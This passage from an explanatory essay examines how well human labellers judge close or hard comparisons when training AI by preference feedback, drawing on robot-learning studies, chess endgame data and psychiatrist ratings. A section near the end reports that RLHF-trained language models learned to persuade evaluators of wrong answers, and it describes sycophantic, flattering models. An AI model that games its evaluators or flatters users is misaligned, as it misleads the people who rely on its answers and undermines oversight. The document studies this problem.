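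The labellers were the researchers, though the paper doesn't say how many took part. They knew the tasks well, and their instructions came close to stating the reward function for each of four tasks. For the two-legged walker, for instance, they judged posture first and then speed, preferring the robot that stayed upright. For the running "cheetah", they chose the faster clip or, if the speeds were similar, the one in which the robot travelled further. In clips of equal length, the robot that travels further also has the higher average speed, so the tie-break only had them compare the same quantity again. People who knew less about the tasks would probably have missed more differences.

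The labellers judged 60 pairs at each size of difference, which is enough to show that agreement falls as the difference shrinks, but not whether it reaches chance at some threshold or only approaches it. Someone guessing on 60 pairs will usually be right on between 37% and 63% of them. A logistic labeller facing a gap of 0.1 would average 52.5%, too close to chance to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. The experiment also measured differences in return, so it provides little evidence about whether people notice that a robot could have done better.

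Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, let people decline to choose. As the difference in return grew, people stated a clear preference more often, and the preferences they stated were more accurate.

People also seem to have some idea of when they cannot tell. In a test with a four-legged robot in *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), people called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did state a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time, and always right on pairs that scored above 0.3 on the paper's measure of how easy a pair is to judge. This fits a threshold better than it fits constant guessing, although a logistic labeller who presses "can't tell" when unsure could produce much the same pattern.

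Kadokawa and colleagues also point out that two clips can look quite different and still be hard to rank, because they are equally good or equally bad. A labeller may see that one robot takes longer strides without knowing whether that is an improvement, and slow motion would not help them decide.

Close pairs are common because programs often look for them. A popular method trains several reward functions at once and asks about the pairs on which they disagree most. Under simplifying assumptions, Mu and colleagues prove in *S-EPOA* that this disagreement tends to grow as the difference in return shrinks. In their simulations, a labeller who could not separate similar segments could judge only between 24% and 36% of the pairs that this method chose. (Their own method chooses pairs that differ more.)

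### Ratings that drift

Some evidence of inconsistency comes from people who rated one behaviour at a time. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person watched five minutes of bowling and ten minutes of each other game, continually rating the agent from −1 to 1.

The researchers used an image-recognition network to find moments that looked alike. For most people in most games, similar moments did not receive similar ratings. They also picked pairs of nearly identical moments, at least 100 time steps apart, from one person's sessions, and the ratings often differed greatly. The pattern was weaker in bowling, where games are shorter and the scene changes less.

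Ji and Chen think that people's standards change as the agent learns. Early in a treasure hunt, a person may reward an agent for wandering about, but later they expect it to head for the treasure. This is different from failing to see a difference, because someone whose standards have risen may still rank two clips correctly side by side, where the same standard applies to both. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, since wandering is more useful near the start of a search than over ground the agent has already covered. The ratings are therefore better evidence of why researchers prefer comparisons than of how small a difference people can see.

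To make the ratings more useful, Ji and Chen turned them into comparisons. They compared only ratings given within the same five seconds, which produced 45 pairs from every ten ratings, and treated two ratings as equal if they differed by less than 5% of the scale. The trained agents performed worse without this margin, apparently because the program learned from tiny, meaningless changes in the ratings. The margin works like Luce's threshold, but the researchers chose its size and used the same one for everyone.

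### Simulated labellers

Most experiments on learning from comparisons use simulated labellers, so researchers must choose which mistakes to build in. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a widely used set of mistakes, all based on the true rewards in a clip.

| Simulated labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the segment with the higher return |
| "Equal" | Answers "same" if the returns differ by less than a set amount |
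| "Skip" | Gives no answer if both returns are below a set level |
| "Mistake" | Picks the higher return, then reverses 10% of the answers at random |
| Short-sighted | Counts each reward 10% less for every step further from the end of the clip |
| Logistic | Chooses at random, with probabilities from the logistic formula |

Only the "equal" labeller has a threshold like Luce's. The "mistake" labeller is just as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, so it models accidental errors better than limits of perception. The short-sighted labeller gives more weight to later steps in a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries about 0.6% of the weight of the last. A large difference can therefore go unnoticed if it comes early.

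Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with the "mistake" and logistic labellers. On four-legged walking, a hard task, the "equal" and "skip" labellers led to better results than the perfect one, probably because the perfect labeller gives only the order of two segments, while a "same" label also indicates that the gap is small.

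This suggests that missing a small difference does little harm if the labeller admits it, but a confident wrong answer can do a lot of harm. The simulations cannot show how often real people admit it, and they cannot show how large the threshold is because the researcher sets it. Lee and colleagues tested the faults one at a time and acknowledge that any single fault may not match real people exactly. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses their design, but applies all five faults to every pair at once and reports that the fitted rewards then differ substantially from the true ones.

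The simulated labellers also judge by partial return, so on the simple grid even the perfect one could not tell an agent walking towards the goal from one walking away. The tasks in *B-Pref* reward progress at every step, which hides this problem.

Christiano and colleagues built human error into their preference model. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, even when the difference is extreme, so they assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. This turns a logistic probability $P$ into $0.9P + 0.05$. The adjustment matters most for obvious pairs. At a reward gap of 4, it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 98% to 93%, but at a gap of 0.1 it changes 52.5% to about 52.2%. Without it, one mistake on an obvious pair could distort the fitted rewards, because the logistic formula gives such an answer a probability near zero.

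### How many answers a small difference needs

If small differences do leave a trace, a program can find them by asking more often. Suppose many people compare the same pair, and the program accepts the majority's choice. For a small gap $d$, the logistic formula gives each person a chance of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{4}$ of being right. With $n$ answers, the share of correct ones varies around that value with a standard deviation of about $\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt n}$. The majority is right 95% of the time when the margin $\tfrac{d}{4}$ is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

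$$n \approx \frac{10.8}{d^2}.$$

Each tenfold reduction in the gap requires a hundred times as many answers. The last column is based on an assumed four seconds per answer, the middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues reported.

| Gap | Chance that one answer is right | Answers needed | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | About 10 | 40 seconds |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | About 1,080 | 72 minutes |
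| 0.01 | 50.25% | About 108,000 | 120 hours |

(The standard here is lower than for the regret theorem earlier, where the program had to be reasonably sure that the split was not even.)

Detecting a gap of 0.1 on one pair would take 1,080 answers, more than the 700 that trained each simulated robot in 2017. If 10% of the answers are random, about a quarter more are needed. The answers must also be independent, so asking one person the same question 1,080 times would not work, because they would remember their earlier answers.

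If the gap is below a labeller's threshold, no number of answers to this question is enough. If everyone guesses at random, the majority has a 50% chance of being right, whether there are ten answers or 108,000. If the guesses lean towards the worse segment, more answers increase the program's confidence in the wrong choice.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice. Even if the logistic formula is exactly right, a gap of 0.01 is practically undetectable, because nobody is likely to pay for 108,000 answers about one pair of clips. The distinction would always matter only with unlimited answers, which the regret theorem assumes.

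### The case for settling for near-optimal

Programs usually fit one reward function to all the answers, so an answer about one pair changes the predictions for others.

The three grid segments show how this can reveal a difference that nobody sees. A labeller with a threshold of 1.5 rates two steps equal to a step and a bump, rates a step and a bump equal to two bumps, but prefers two steps to two bumps. If a program gives each segment a score and fits the logistic formula to these answers, no set of scores fits all three exactly. The ties pull neighbouring scores together, while the preference pushes the highest and lowest scores apart. The loss is lowest when the scores are evenly spaced, about 0.76 apart. Two steps therefore score higher than a step and a bump, though the labeller called them equal.

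This method works because indifference isn't transitive. To separate two segments that look equal, the program needs a third that the labeller can tell from one but not the other. The third segment's score must fall in a range only as wide as the gap between the first two scores. Such a segment may well exist when the gap is 1, but finding one when the gap is 0.01 takes luck or a great many segments.

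Shared features also help. In the delivery study, the program could learn the cost of a square of brick from easy comparisons and leave the close comparisons to a planning algorithm. Longer clips might make such costs easier to learn. Suppose each square of road costs 1, and a labeller with the threshold of 1.5 judges a drive over 10 squares of brick equal to one over 20 squares of road. The cost of a square of brick is then between 1.85 and 2.15. With clips ten times as long, the same answer would narrow the range to between 1.985 and 2.015. But if Weber's rule holds for clips of behaviour, the threshold grows with the length of the clip, and longer clips would not narrow the range. None of the experiments described here tested this.

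*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of learning from raters of limited competence, who may answer inconsistently or have a wrong idea of the rewards. The rater's answers follow the logistic formula, applied to the rater's own estimates of the two trajectories' total rewards. A number $\beta$ multiplies the gap between these estimates and measures how deliberately the rater chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the answers are random. A second number, $\lambda$, measures how close the rater's estimates are to the truth.

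The program starts from a fixed set of comparisons. It then repeatedly picks two policies that could each be best on the evidence so far, runs both, and asks the rater to compare the results. The paper's upper limit on the gap between the final policy and the best one is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of these extra comparisons, so four times as many halve it. The limit also falls towards zero as the starting set grows and the rater's skill approaches an expert's. In simulations on two small standard tasks, larger starting sets greatly reduced the gap, even with a rater labelled "mediocre" in the paper.

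This supports the claim that imperfect answers can lead to very good policies. But the paper assumes that the rater follows the logistic formula, in which any difference in return, however small, affects the probability of each answer. Many answers can average out a rater's inconsistency, which causes errors in both directions, but not a wrong idea of the rewards, which causes the same mistake repeatedly. The guarantee is also weak for close pairs. For a rater who knows the rewards exactly, the paper's upper limit on the chance of a wrong answer is $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in return between the two sides of any pair. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, this limit is above 90%, which is uninformative because guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time.

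Better evidence comes from Christiano and colleagues, who compared agents trained on human answers with the same agents trained on answers from a program that always picked the segment with the higher true reward. In the simulated robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. People did better on one task, a four-legged "ant", apparently because they were told to favour a robot that stood upright. In the Atari games, the program often did about as well as people did, using 40% fewer answers. These comparisons are rough, since each human result comes from a single run. But if missing small differences ruined training, the program should have outperformed people by much more.

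Pooling can also work across people. Ji and Chen fitted a separate reward function to each of their 50 raters and combined the functions' votes on pairs of clips. Agents trained on the votes outperformed agents trained on the raw ratings in all three games. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, they also did better than agents trained on a reward that experts had designed. The votes worked about as well with all 50 raters as with the 15 who had scored highest on cognitive tests. These results don't show that the agents were close to optimal, because an expert's reward can itself be a poor guide.

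### The case against

Small losses can also add up. If an agent gives up 0.1 in expected reward at every decision, it loses 10 over a hundred decisions. The earlier limit on the loss from wrong beliefs, $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, uses the same arithmetic, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Whether labellers can catch such a loss depends on the mistakes that cause it. Suppose a van wastes one move in ten. Labellers will usually see nothing wrong in a clip of two moves, but over a trip of a hundred moves the gap is 10 moves, and a logistic labeller would almost never miss it. Longer clips solve this problem but make it harder to work out which moves were at fault.

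Now suppose the van wastes nothing but takes a risk at each move, with a one in a thousand chance of an accident that causes a loss of 100. The average loss is again 0.1 per decision, but 95% of 50-move clips and 90% of 100-move trips show no accident. Unless labellers can recognise the risk itself, most pairs will look the same to them.

How labellers answer when neither van has an accident matters a great deal. If they compare a risky trip with a safe one and guess in those cases, they will be right about 55% of the time, and it would take about 300 pairs of trips for the majority of answers to be right 95% of the time. If they answer "same" instead, one accident is enough to show which option is risky, and 30 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing one. An interface that forces a choice can therefore require ten times as many comparisons to find a rare danger.

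Easy comparisons also become scarcer as the agent improves. Kadokawa and colleagues note that each new policy is usually a small revision of the previous one, so its clips tend to resemble one another. Early in training, a labeller compares a robot that falls over with one that stands, but later both clips show competent walking, and they may differ in ways that never appeared in the earlier clips. The quality of a landing, for example, can be compared only once the robot can complete a backflip, and pooling cannot help with a feature that appears only in close pairs.

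Mu and colleagues give some idea of where this matters in *CLARIFY*. They trained a simulated robot arm on answers from simulated labellers who declined to compare similar segments, and who declined more pairs at higher skip rates. The table compares the arm's success rates with those of a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | Skip rate 0.5 | Skip rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
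| Pulling a handle from the side | 99.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 98.6% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 79.4% | 68.0% | 59.7% |
| Hammering a nail | 72.0% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| Inserting a peg | 88.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| Closing a box | 94.9% | 29.4% | 17.5% |

The robot did nearly as well without the close comparisons when it had to turn a dial or pull a handle, but far worse when it had to insert a peg. Inserting a peg may require more precise judgements, since a peg that is almost in the hole is a failure. The robot may also have failed because it had too few answers of any kind. These results can't separate the two explanations because they don't include labellers who answered the close pairs too. Raising the skip rate made little difference to hammering or inserting the peg, which suggests that the missing close pairs were not the main problem in those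 tasks.

Near-optimal behaviour is good enough when the same few features recur, when labellers say "same" or guess without favouring either option if they cannot tell, and when a loss of a few per cent is acceptable. Delivery routes on a grid meet all these conditions. The slow van could waste its ten moves in a hundred and still score above 0.9, as on the simple grid. The risky van could also score above 0.9, although it has an accident on almost one trip in ten. Its high score would not show that it is safe, and neither would a large number of answers from people who watched short clips in which nothing went wrong.

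## What happens to judgement as tasks get harder

A difference between two behaviours can be large and still be hard to see. In a chess endgame, one plausible move may keep a certain win while another gives it up, and a beginner may not be able to tell which is better. The regret model doesn't account for this difficulty because it predicts people's answers only from the size of the difference. It therefore implies that a move that loses half a point is as easy to spot in a simple position as in a complicated one.

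Most simulated labellers model difficulty as extra random error, which can be averaged out by collecting more answers. But a hard task may also lead people to err in the same direction.

### Random errors and leaning errors

Suppose clip A is better than clip B by 0.1, but B looks better, and its looks add 0.2 to its score in the labeller's mind. The labeller then answers as though A were worse by 0.1, and the logistic formula gives

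$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.1 - 0.2)}} \approx 0.475.$$

A single answer is only slightly worse than a coin toss, but the majority verdict gets worse as the answers accumulate.

| Independent answers | Chance that the majority is right, no pull | Chance that the majority is right, pull of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 101 | 69% | 31% |
| 1,001 | 94% | 6% |
| 10,001 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

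The 1,080 answers that would otherwise give the right verdict 95% of the time now give the wrong one just as often.

The pull lowers accuracy only slightly on obvious pairs. If A is better by 1 and B looks better, 69% of labellers still choose A, compared with 73% without the pull. The pull helps when the better clip also looks better, since a gap of 0.1 then feels like 0.3 and 57.4% of answers are right. If looks favour the better clip in half of the close pairs, average accuracy is 52.5%, the same as with no pull. A researcher who measured only average accuracy would therefore miss the problem, and would have to examine separately the pairs in which the better behaviour looks worse.

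Training can make those pairs more common. A reward model fitted to these answers will assign appearance a value of 0.2, and the agent will learn to do whatever raises its score. If appearance is easier to improve than actual performance, the agent will improve appearance first.

Errors caused by bias can cancel out if people are biased in different directions. If half the labellers favour smooth movement and the other half distrust it equally, average accuracy returns to about 52.5%. Pooling answers from varied people therefore offers some protection, but only against biases they don't share.

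### Where the difficulty comes from

The consequences of behaviour often appear after a clip has ended. If labellers make different guesses about what happens next, their errors are partly random. But short clips also bias labellers against behaviour that has a drawback now and a benefit later, because the clip shows only the drawback. For example, a van that makes a detour to refuel looks worse than one that drives straight on and runs out of fuel ten minutes later.

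A clip may also have too many features to weigh. Suppose nine features matter equally, and clip A is better on five of them and clip B on four. A labeller who has time to check only three, picked at random, will choose A about 60% of the time, and the majority of about 70 such answers will be right 95% of the time. But if everyone checks the same three because they are the easiest to see, and B is better on two of those, everyone will choose B. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of two clips with a small but important difference that is easy to miss because the football is barely visible.

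Labellers who lack expertise may guess or use a rule of thumb, such as that capturing a piece is good. People use these rules because they usually work, but when one fails, it misleads everyone who relies on it. Time limits have a similar effect because they stop labellers before they have worked out the consequences, leaving them with first impressions that other people may well share.

Finally, an agent that practises millions of times may find a good method that no person would use, and labellers may mark it down for being unfamiliar. This error is systematic, and it matters most when labellers compare very good behaviours, because the best behaviour may be something nobody has seen before.

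### How long a clip to show

Longer clips show more of an action's consequences. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues used 50-step clips from robot-arm tasks that lasted 500 steps. A robot's mistake may not cause visible trouble until later. The table shows the share of clips containing such a mistake that also show the resulting trouble, excluding mistakes near the start or end of a run.

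| Clip length | Trouble 30 steps later | Trouble 60 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 40% | 0% |
| 100 steps | 70% | 40% |
| 200 steps | 85% | 70% |

But a clip of 200 steps takes four times as long to watch as one of 50, and a labeller comparing two of them has to keep 400 steps in mind. People may also forget how a long clip began. The short-sighted simulated labeller in *B-Pref* gives a penalty 30 steps before the end only 4% of its full weight. If people judge clips in a similar way, a longer clip will show them the trouble, but they will give less weight to the earlier steps and favour behaviour that ends well. Subjects in the delivery study gave the starting position too little weight even in clips of three moves.

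The best length probably depends on the delay between a decision and its consequences, which researchers may not know in advance. *SP3O* varied the length systematically, but with simulated labellers, who don't get tired or forget.

Even a labeller who reads all of a language model's answer may not see its consequences, which can come later, when someone runs the program or follows the advice.

### Chess endgames

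Chess endgames offer a clean test of how difficulty affects decisions, because computers have solved them. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used tablebases, which list the result with best play for every position with up to six pieces. It counted a move as a blunder if the move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. If a win is worth one point and a draw half a point, every blunder has a regret of at least half a point and all other moves have zero regret.

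The players were choosing moves in their own games, not comparing two moves they were shown. The results therefore show how hard it is to find a good move, which is related to judging one but not the same.

The data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by the world's strongest players in tournaments. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that were blunders. Error rates rose steadily with this share, roughly matching a simple formula that assumes a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder. The best-fitting value of $c$ was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players, which gives the following error rates.

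| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 21% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

The difficulty of a position affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Raising the share of available moves that were blunders by 20 percentage points increased errors more than an extra 600 rating points reduced them, although a player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97% against the weaker one. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were.

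The difficulty of the position also mattered more than time. In games that allowed each player three minutes in total, blunders increased sharply in the last few seconds, but having more than about ten seconds left made little difference. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players who had over a minute left but faced positions where the share of available moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher. Extra time helped stronger players more. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they didn't know what to do.

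The researchers also trained a program to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders. It was right 75% of the time when it used the difficulty of the position, 55% when it used only the players' ratings and 53% when it used only the time left.

These error rates don't apply directly to labellers, because much of the difficulty comes from the number of bad moves available, and a labeller who compares two moves faces at most one bad one. If the same formula held for pairs, an amateur would choose a safe move over a blunder 94% of the time, and a top player 99%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the formula averages over all blunders, including those that no serious player would consider. As an agent improves, it will stop making those blunders, and labellers will have to judge the more plausible ones.

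Difficulty in the chess data also depends on more than the number of safe moves and blunders available. When Anderson and colleagues held both numbers fixed, a program could still predict errors with about 70% accuracy from the positions the opponent would face next. In positions with only one safe move, players erred more often when the wrong moves left the opponent many ways to err in turn, probably because a mistake is harder to recognise when the reply that punishes it is hard to find. However, the pattern reversed in positions with only one possible blunder, and the researchers could not explain why.

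The best evidence of systematic errors comes from positions that arose thousands of times in the amateur games. Stronger players erred less in most of these positions, but in several they erred more than weaker players. They were not taking deliberate risks, because in each example the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw. If difficulty only added randomness that skill reduces, stronger players should not err more. Perhaps they had learned a rule that works in most endgames but fails in these. The pattern does not show that most of them chose the wrong move, since an error rate can rise with skill and remain below half.

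Anderson and colleagues ran one experiment with comparisons, an online quiz. It showed people two positions, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which of them White had blundered. About 720 people gave some 6,000 answers and got 69% right, while a program got 79%. But the quiz asked people to predict where somebody else had gone wrong, not to judge which of two moves was better.

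### The clip with the lower score

In a labelling study by Cao and colleagues, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to open a window. They practised briefly beforehand, and a number above each clip showed its total true reward. Even so, in pairs like one shown in the paper, most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total. The paper's explanation is that behaviour can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

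This could be a leaning error like the one in the worked example, but the volunteers may also have been right. The number on the screen was partial return, and the reward for this task depends on how far the window is open and how close the robot's hand is to the handle. A robot resting its hand on the handle of an open window therefore earns the maximum at every step, while a robot skilfully opening a window earns less until it has finished. Someone who judged by regret would have no reason to prefer the first robot. We would need to know the regret of each clip to tell whether appearances had misled the volunteers.

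Cao and colleagues see the gap between the reward and human judgement as the reason for asking people, and they don't treat the volunteers' preference for the lower total as a mistake. They don't report how often the volunteers chose it, so the episode illustrates such choices but doesn't show how common they are.

A robot trained with the volunteers' 400 answers learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained by an older method. But that robot also started with a simple hand-written reward for moving its hand towards the handle, so the answers may have contributed only a little to the improvement.

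### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Li and colleagues used simulated labellers to study the effect of concentrating errors in particular kinds of pairs. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the correct answers and varied which ones they reversed. The agents learned with RIME, a method that tries to filter out mistakes by looking for answers that strongly contradict its current predictions. The table shows average scores on three simulated running and walking tasks when 30% of the answers were wrong.

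| Which answers were wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs that the fitted rewards scored most nearly equal | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of the last two kinds | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Every kind of concentrated error in the table did more damage than random error on the cheetah and quadruped tasks, but most kinds did less on the walker task. Each figure is the average of only five runs, which varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

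The filter causes some of the damage by missing wrong answers about pairs that the program already rates as close, because these answers don't strongly contradict its predictions. RIME, the only one of the four learning methods with a filter, was not the best in 94% of the cheetah settings, 63% of the walker settings and 56% of the quadruped settings.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, as labellers. Their results on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, support the view that errors in hard comparisons do little harm. The smallest model got 46% of the comparisons wrong, yet the agent's final score was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same proportion of errors fell at random. The model had mostly confused similar images, which does little harm because the states they show are nearly equally good. In a harder task, pushing a football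 into a goal with a robot arm, the models got between 30% and 46% of the comparisons wrong and no agent learned to score. Agents also failed with random errors at the same rates, so the harm from the two kinds of error cannot be compared on this task.

In most of these experiments, the simulated labeller is more likely to be wrong about certain pairs but doesn't favour clips with some attractive feature, so they test how errors are distributed across pairs better than they test bias towards one kind of clip. The exception, which is partly accidental, is the formula for joint forces. It makes the chance of an error depend on which clip comes first, so a difference of 1 in the average force gives an error rate of 67% in one order and 33% in the other. Elsewhere, the paper assumes the order makes no difference.

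Errors on pairs that the fitted rewards score as nearly equal come closest to the worked example, because the labeller gets every selected pair wrong and would make the same mistake if asked again. But researchers chose this pattern of errors, and Li and colleagues call for studies with real users to find out how often people make them.

### Experts who disagree

Expertise should help in tasks that ordinary labellers cannot judge. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language-model answers to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

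The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Quality | Correlation, one rater | Correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
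|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| All eight together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

The disagreements were systematic. One psychiatrist gave a higher score than another in 52% of cases and a lower one in only 15%. The raters disagreed most about whether a model was clear about its limits. The strictest rater gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because the answers didn't state that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A more lenient colleague thought it was enough to suggest professional help.

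More ratings from the same three people would give a precise average of their clinical philosophies without removing the differences between them, and that average may match none of the three. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts to state their approach beforehand and keeping the ratings separate.

But the study is weaker evidence about comparisons than its statistics suggest. If one rater scored every answer two points lower than another, both measures would show serious disagreement, even though the raters would agree on which answer in every pair was better. The negative alpha for boundaries could arise this way, so it doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. The strict rater's scores barely rank the answers, since in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs both answers would have scored 2.

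It also doesn't show that any of the psychiatrists were wrong. One said, "There's no blood test for a good response." They may have valued different things, or valued the same things but expected different consequences. One said that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said that raters had to imagine who would receive the answer and might imagine different people. Both comments fit the view that people judge behaviour by what they expect to happen next.

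The average deviation between ratings was larger for answers that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts (0.598) than for answers that risked punishing behaviour related to attention disorders (0.461), a statistically significant difference. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, though in their table the figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher (0.602). Disagreement was greatest for severe cases (0.552), but it did not rise steadily with severity, as mild cases (0.512) produced more than moderate ones (0.497).

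### Wrong answers that convince people

Language models provide the clearest example of training that exploits a bias in human judgement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback, the models were better at persuading these evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before. Random errors in judgement could not explain this increase, because training had made wrong answers more persuasive.

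*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against a model of those preferences sometimes produced answers that were more agreeable but less truthful. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

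This pull towards agreement resembles the 0.2 in the worked example. A labeller who knows the answer to an easy question will usually reject a flattering mistake. On a hard question, the evidence for the right answer is harder to see, but agreement is just as pleasant. Agreement would therefore probably matter more as questions get harder, even if the pull stayed the same size. The later findings don't test this, because they concern how often models agree with people, not how that changes with difficulty.

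### When judging is easier than doing

The usual reply is that people can judge work they could not do themselves. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the labeller to a sports coach, whose advice helps professional athletes although the coach cannot perform at their level. They use the comparison to argue for collecting human guidance and don't test it, but it surely holds for many tasks.

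Human comparison works best when the hard part is carrying out the action. People who can't do gymnastics can still see that a gymnast has landed badly. Comparison also works when a task is hard because there are many possibilities to search, but the results are easy to measure. A van that has to visit 20 places and return to where it started has about 60 million billion possible routes, but a labeller can find the better of two routes just by adding up the length of each.

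The advantage shrinks if the labeller sees only the first five stops of each route. To compare these partial routes by regret, the labeller needs to know the best way to visit the remaining places, which is nearly the original problem. Partial behaviour can therefore be very hard to judge even when complete behaviour is easy to judge.

For single decisions, judging can only be so much easier than acting. In chess, anyone who can correctly judge which of any two moves is better can also play perfectly, given enough time. In a position with 20 legal moves, they could compare two, keep the better one and compare it with the next, and they would have a best move after 19 comparisons. So when elite players blunder in positions with six pieces or fewer, they must have misjudged a comparison or not had time to make it.

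Judging can still be easier than doing in practice, because a labeller compares one pair at a time and many pairs are easy. But by this argument, people could judge every close pair of decisions correctly only if they could already find the best decision themselves. A coach can help an athlete improve without being able to recognise the last small improvement possible.

### A test with a known best answer

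Researchers could settle much of this by asking people to compare moves in chess endgames. They could show two moves from the same winning position, one that keeps the win and one that allows a draw, so the gap in regret is always half a point. Then they could vary how long the difference takes to show on the board, how many pieces remain and how much time people have.

They would also need to vary whether the move that looks better is correct. The obvious move, such as a capture, could be correct in half of the pairs and a mistake in the other half. If difficulty only adds randomness, accuracy should fall towards 50% at about the same rate in both halves. If difficulty also pushes people towards the obvious move, accuracy should fall faster where that move is wrong, and it may drop below 50%. Reliably distinguishing 40% accuracy from guessing would take about 150 independent answers.

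To test how people judge near-optimal behaviour, researchers could use endgame tablebases that record how many moves a win takes, and ask people to compare a move that wins in 12 with one that wins in 14. A delivery grid would also work, because a computer can still find the best route on a larger map with roadblocks. Researchers could show people the same pairs of routes for 3, 10 or 30 moves and find the length at which they begin to lose track of them.

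The experiment should include both beginners and strong players. In most positions the strong players would presumably judge better, and recruiting more skilled labellers would be worth the cost. The most important positions to test are those where strong players blunder more often than weaker ones. If strong players also prefer the wrong move there when they see it beside the right one, collecting more answers or recruiting more expert labellers would not correct the mistake.

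## Which displays and question formats help

If most people misjudge a pair of clips in the same way, a different interface may help where more answers or more skilled labellers would not. Researchers have changed which pairs people see, how the screen shows them and which answers they may give, and most report an improvement. But some measured whether people chose the better clip, while others measured how fast people worked, how much they liked the interface or how well a robot performed afterwards.

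*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists seven qualities of good feedback. They include how easy the feedback is to give, how fully it lets people express what they want, how much the program learns from it and how little it depends on context. Accuracy depends mostly on two others, precision (which random errors reduce) and freedom from bias. An interface can improve some of these qualities without improving the rest.

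### Questions that people can answer

A program that looks for pairs whose answers it can't predict will find two kinds. In some, it doesn't yet know what the labeller wants. In others, the labeller will be close to guessing, and the answer will teach the program very little. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tried to avoid the second kind in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) by choosing pairs with a high *information gain*:

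$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward function})\right].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the labeller's reward function were known, averaged over the reward functions the program treats as possible. This remaining uncertainty comes from the labeller's inconsistency. The gain is therefore high when the program can't predict the answer but the labeller would find the question easy.

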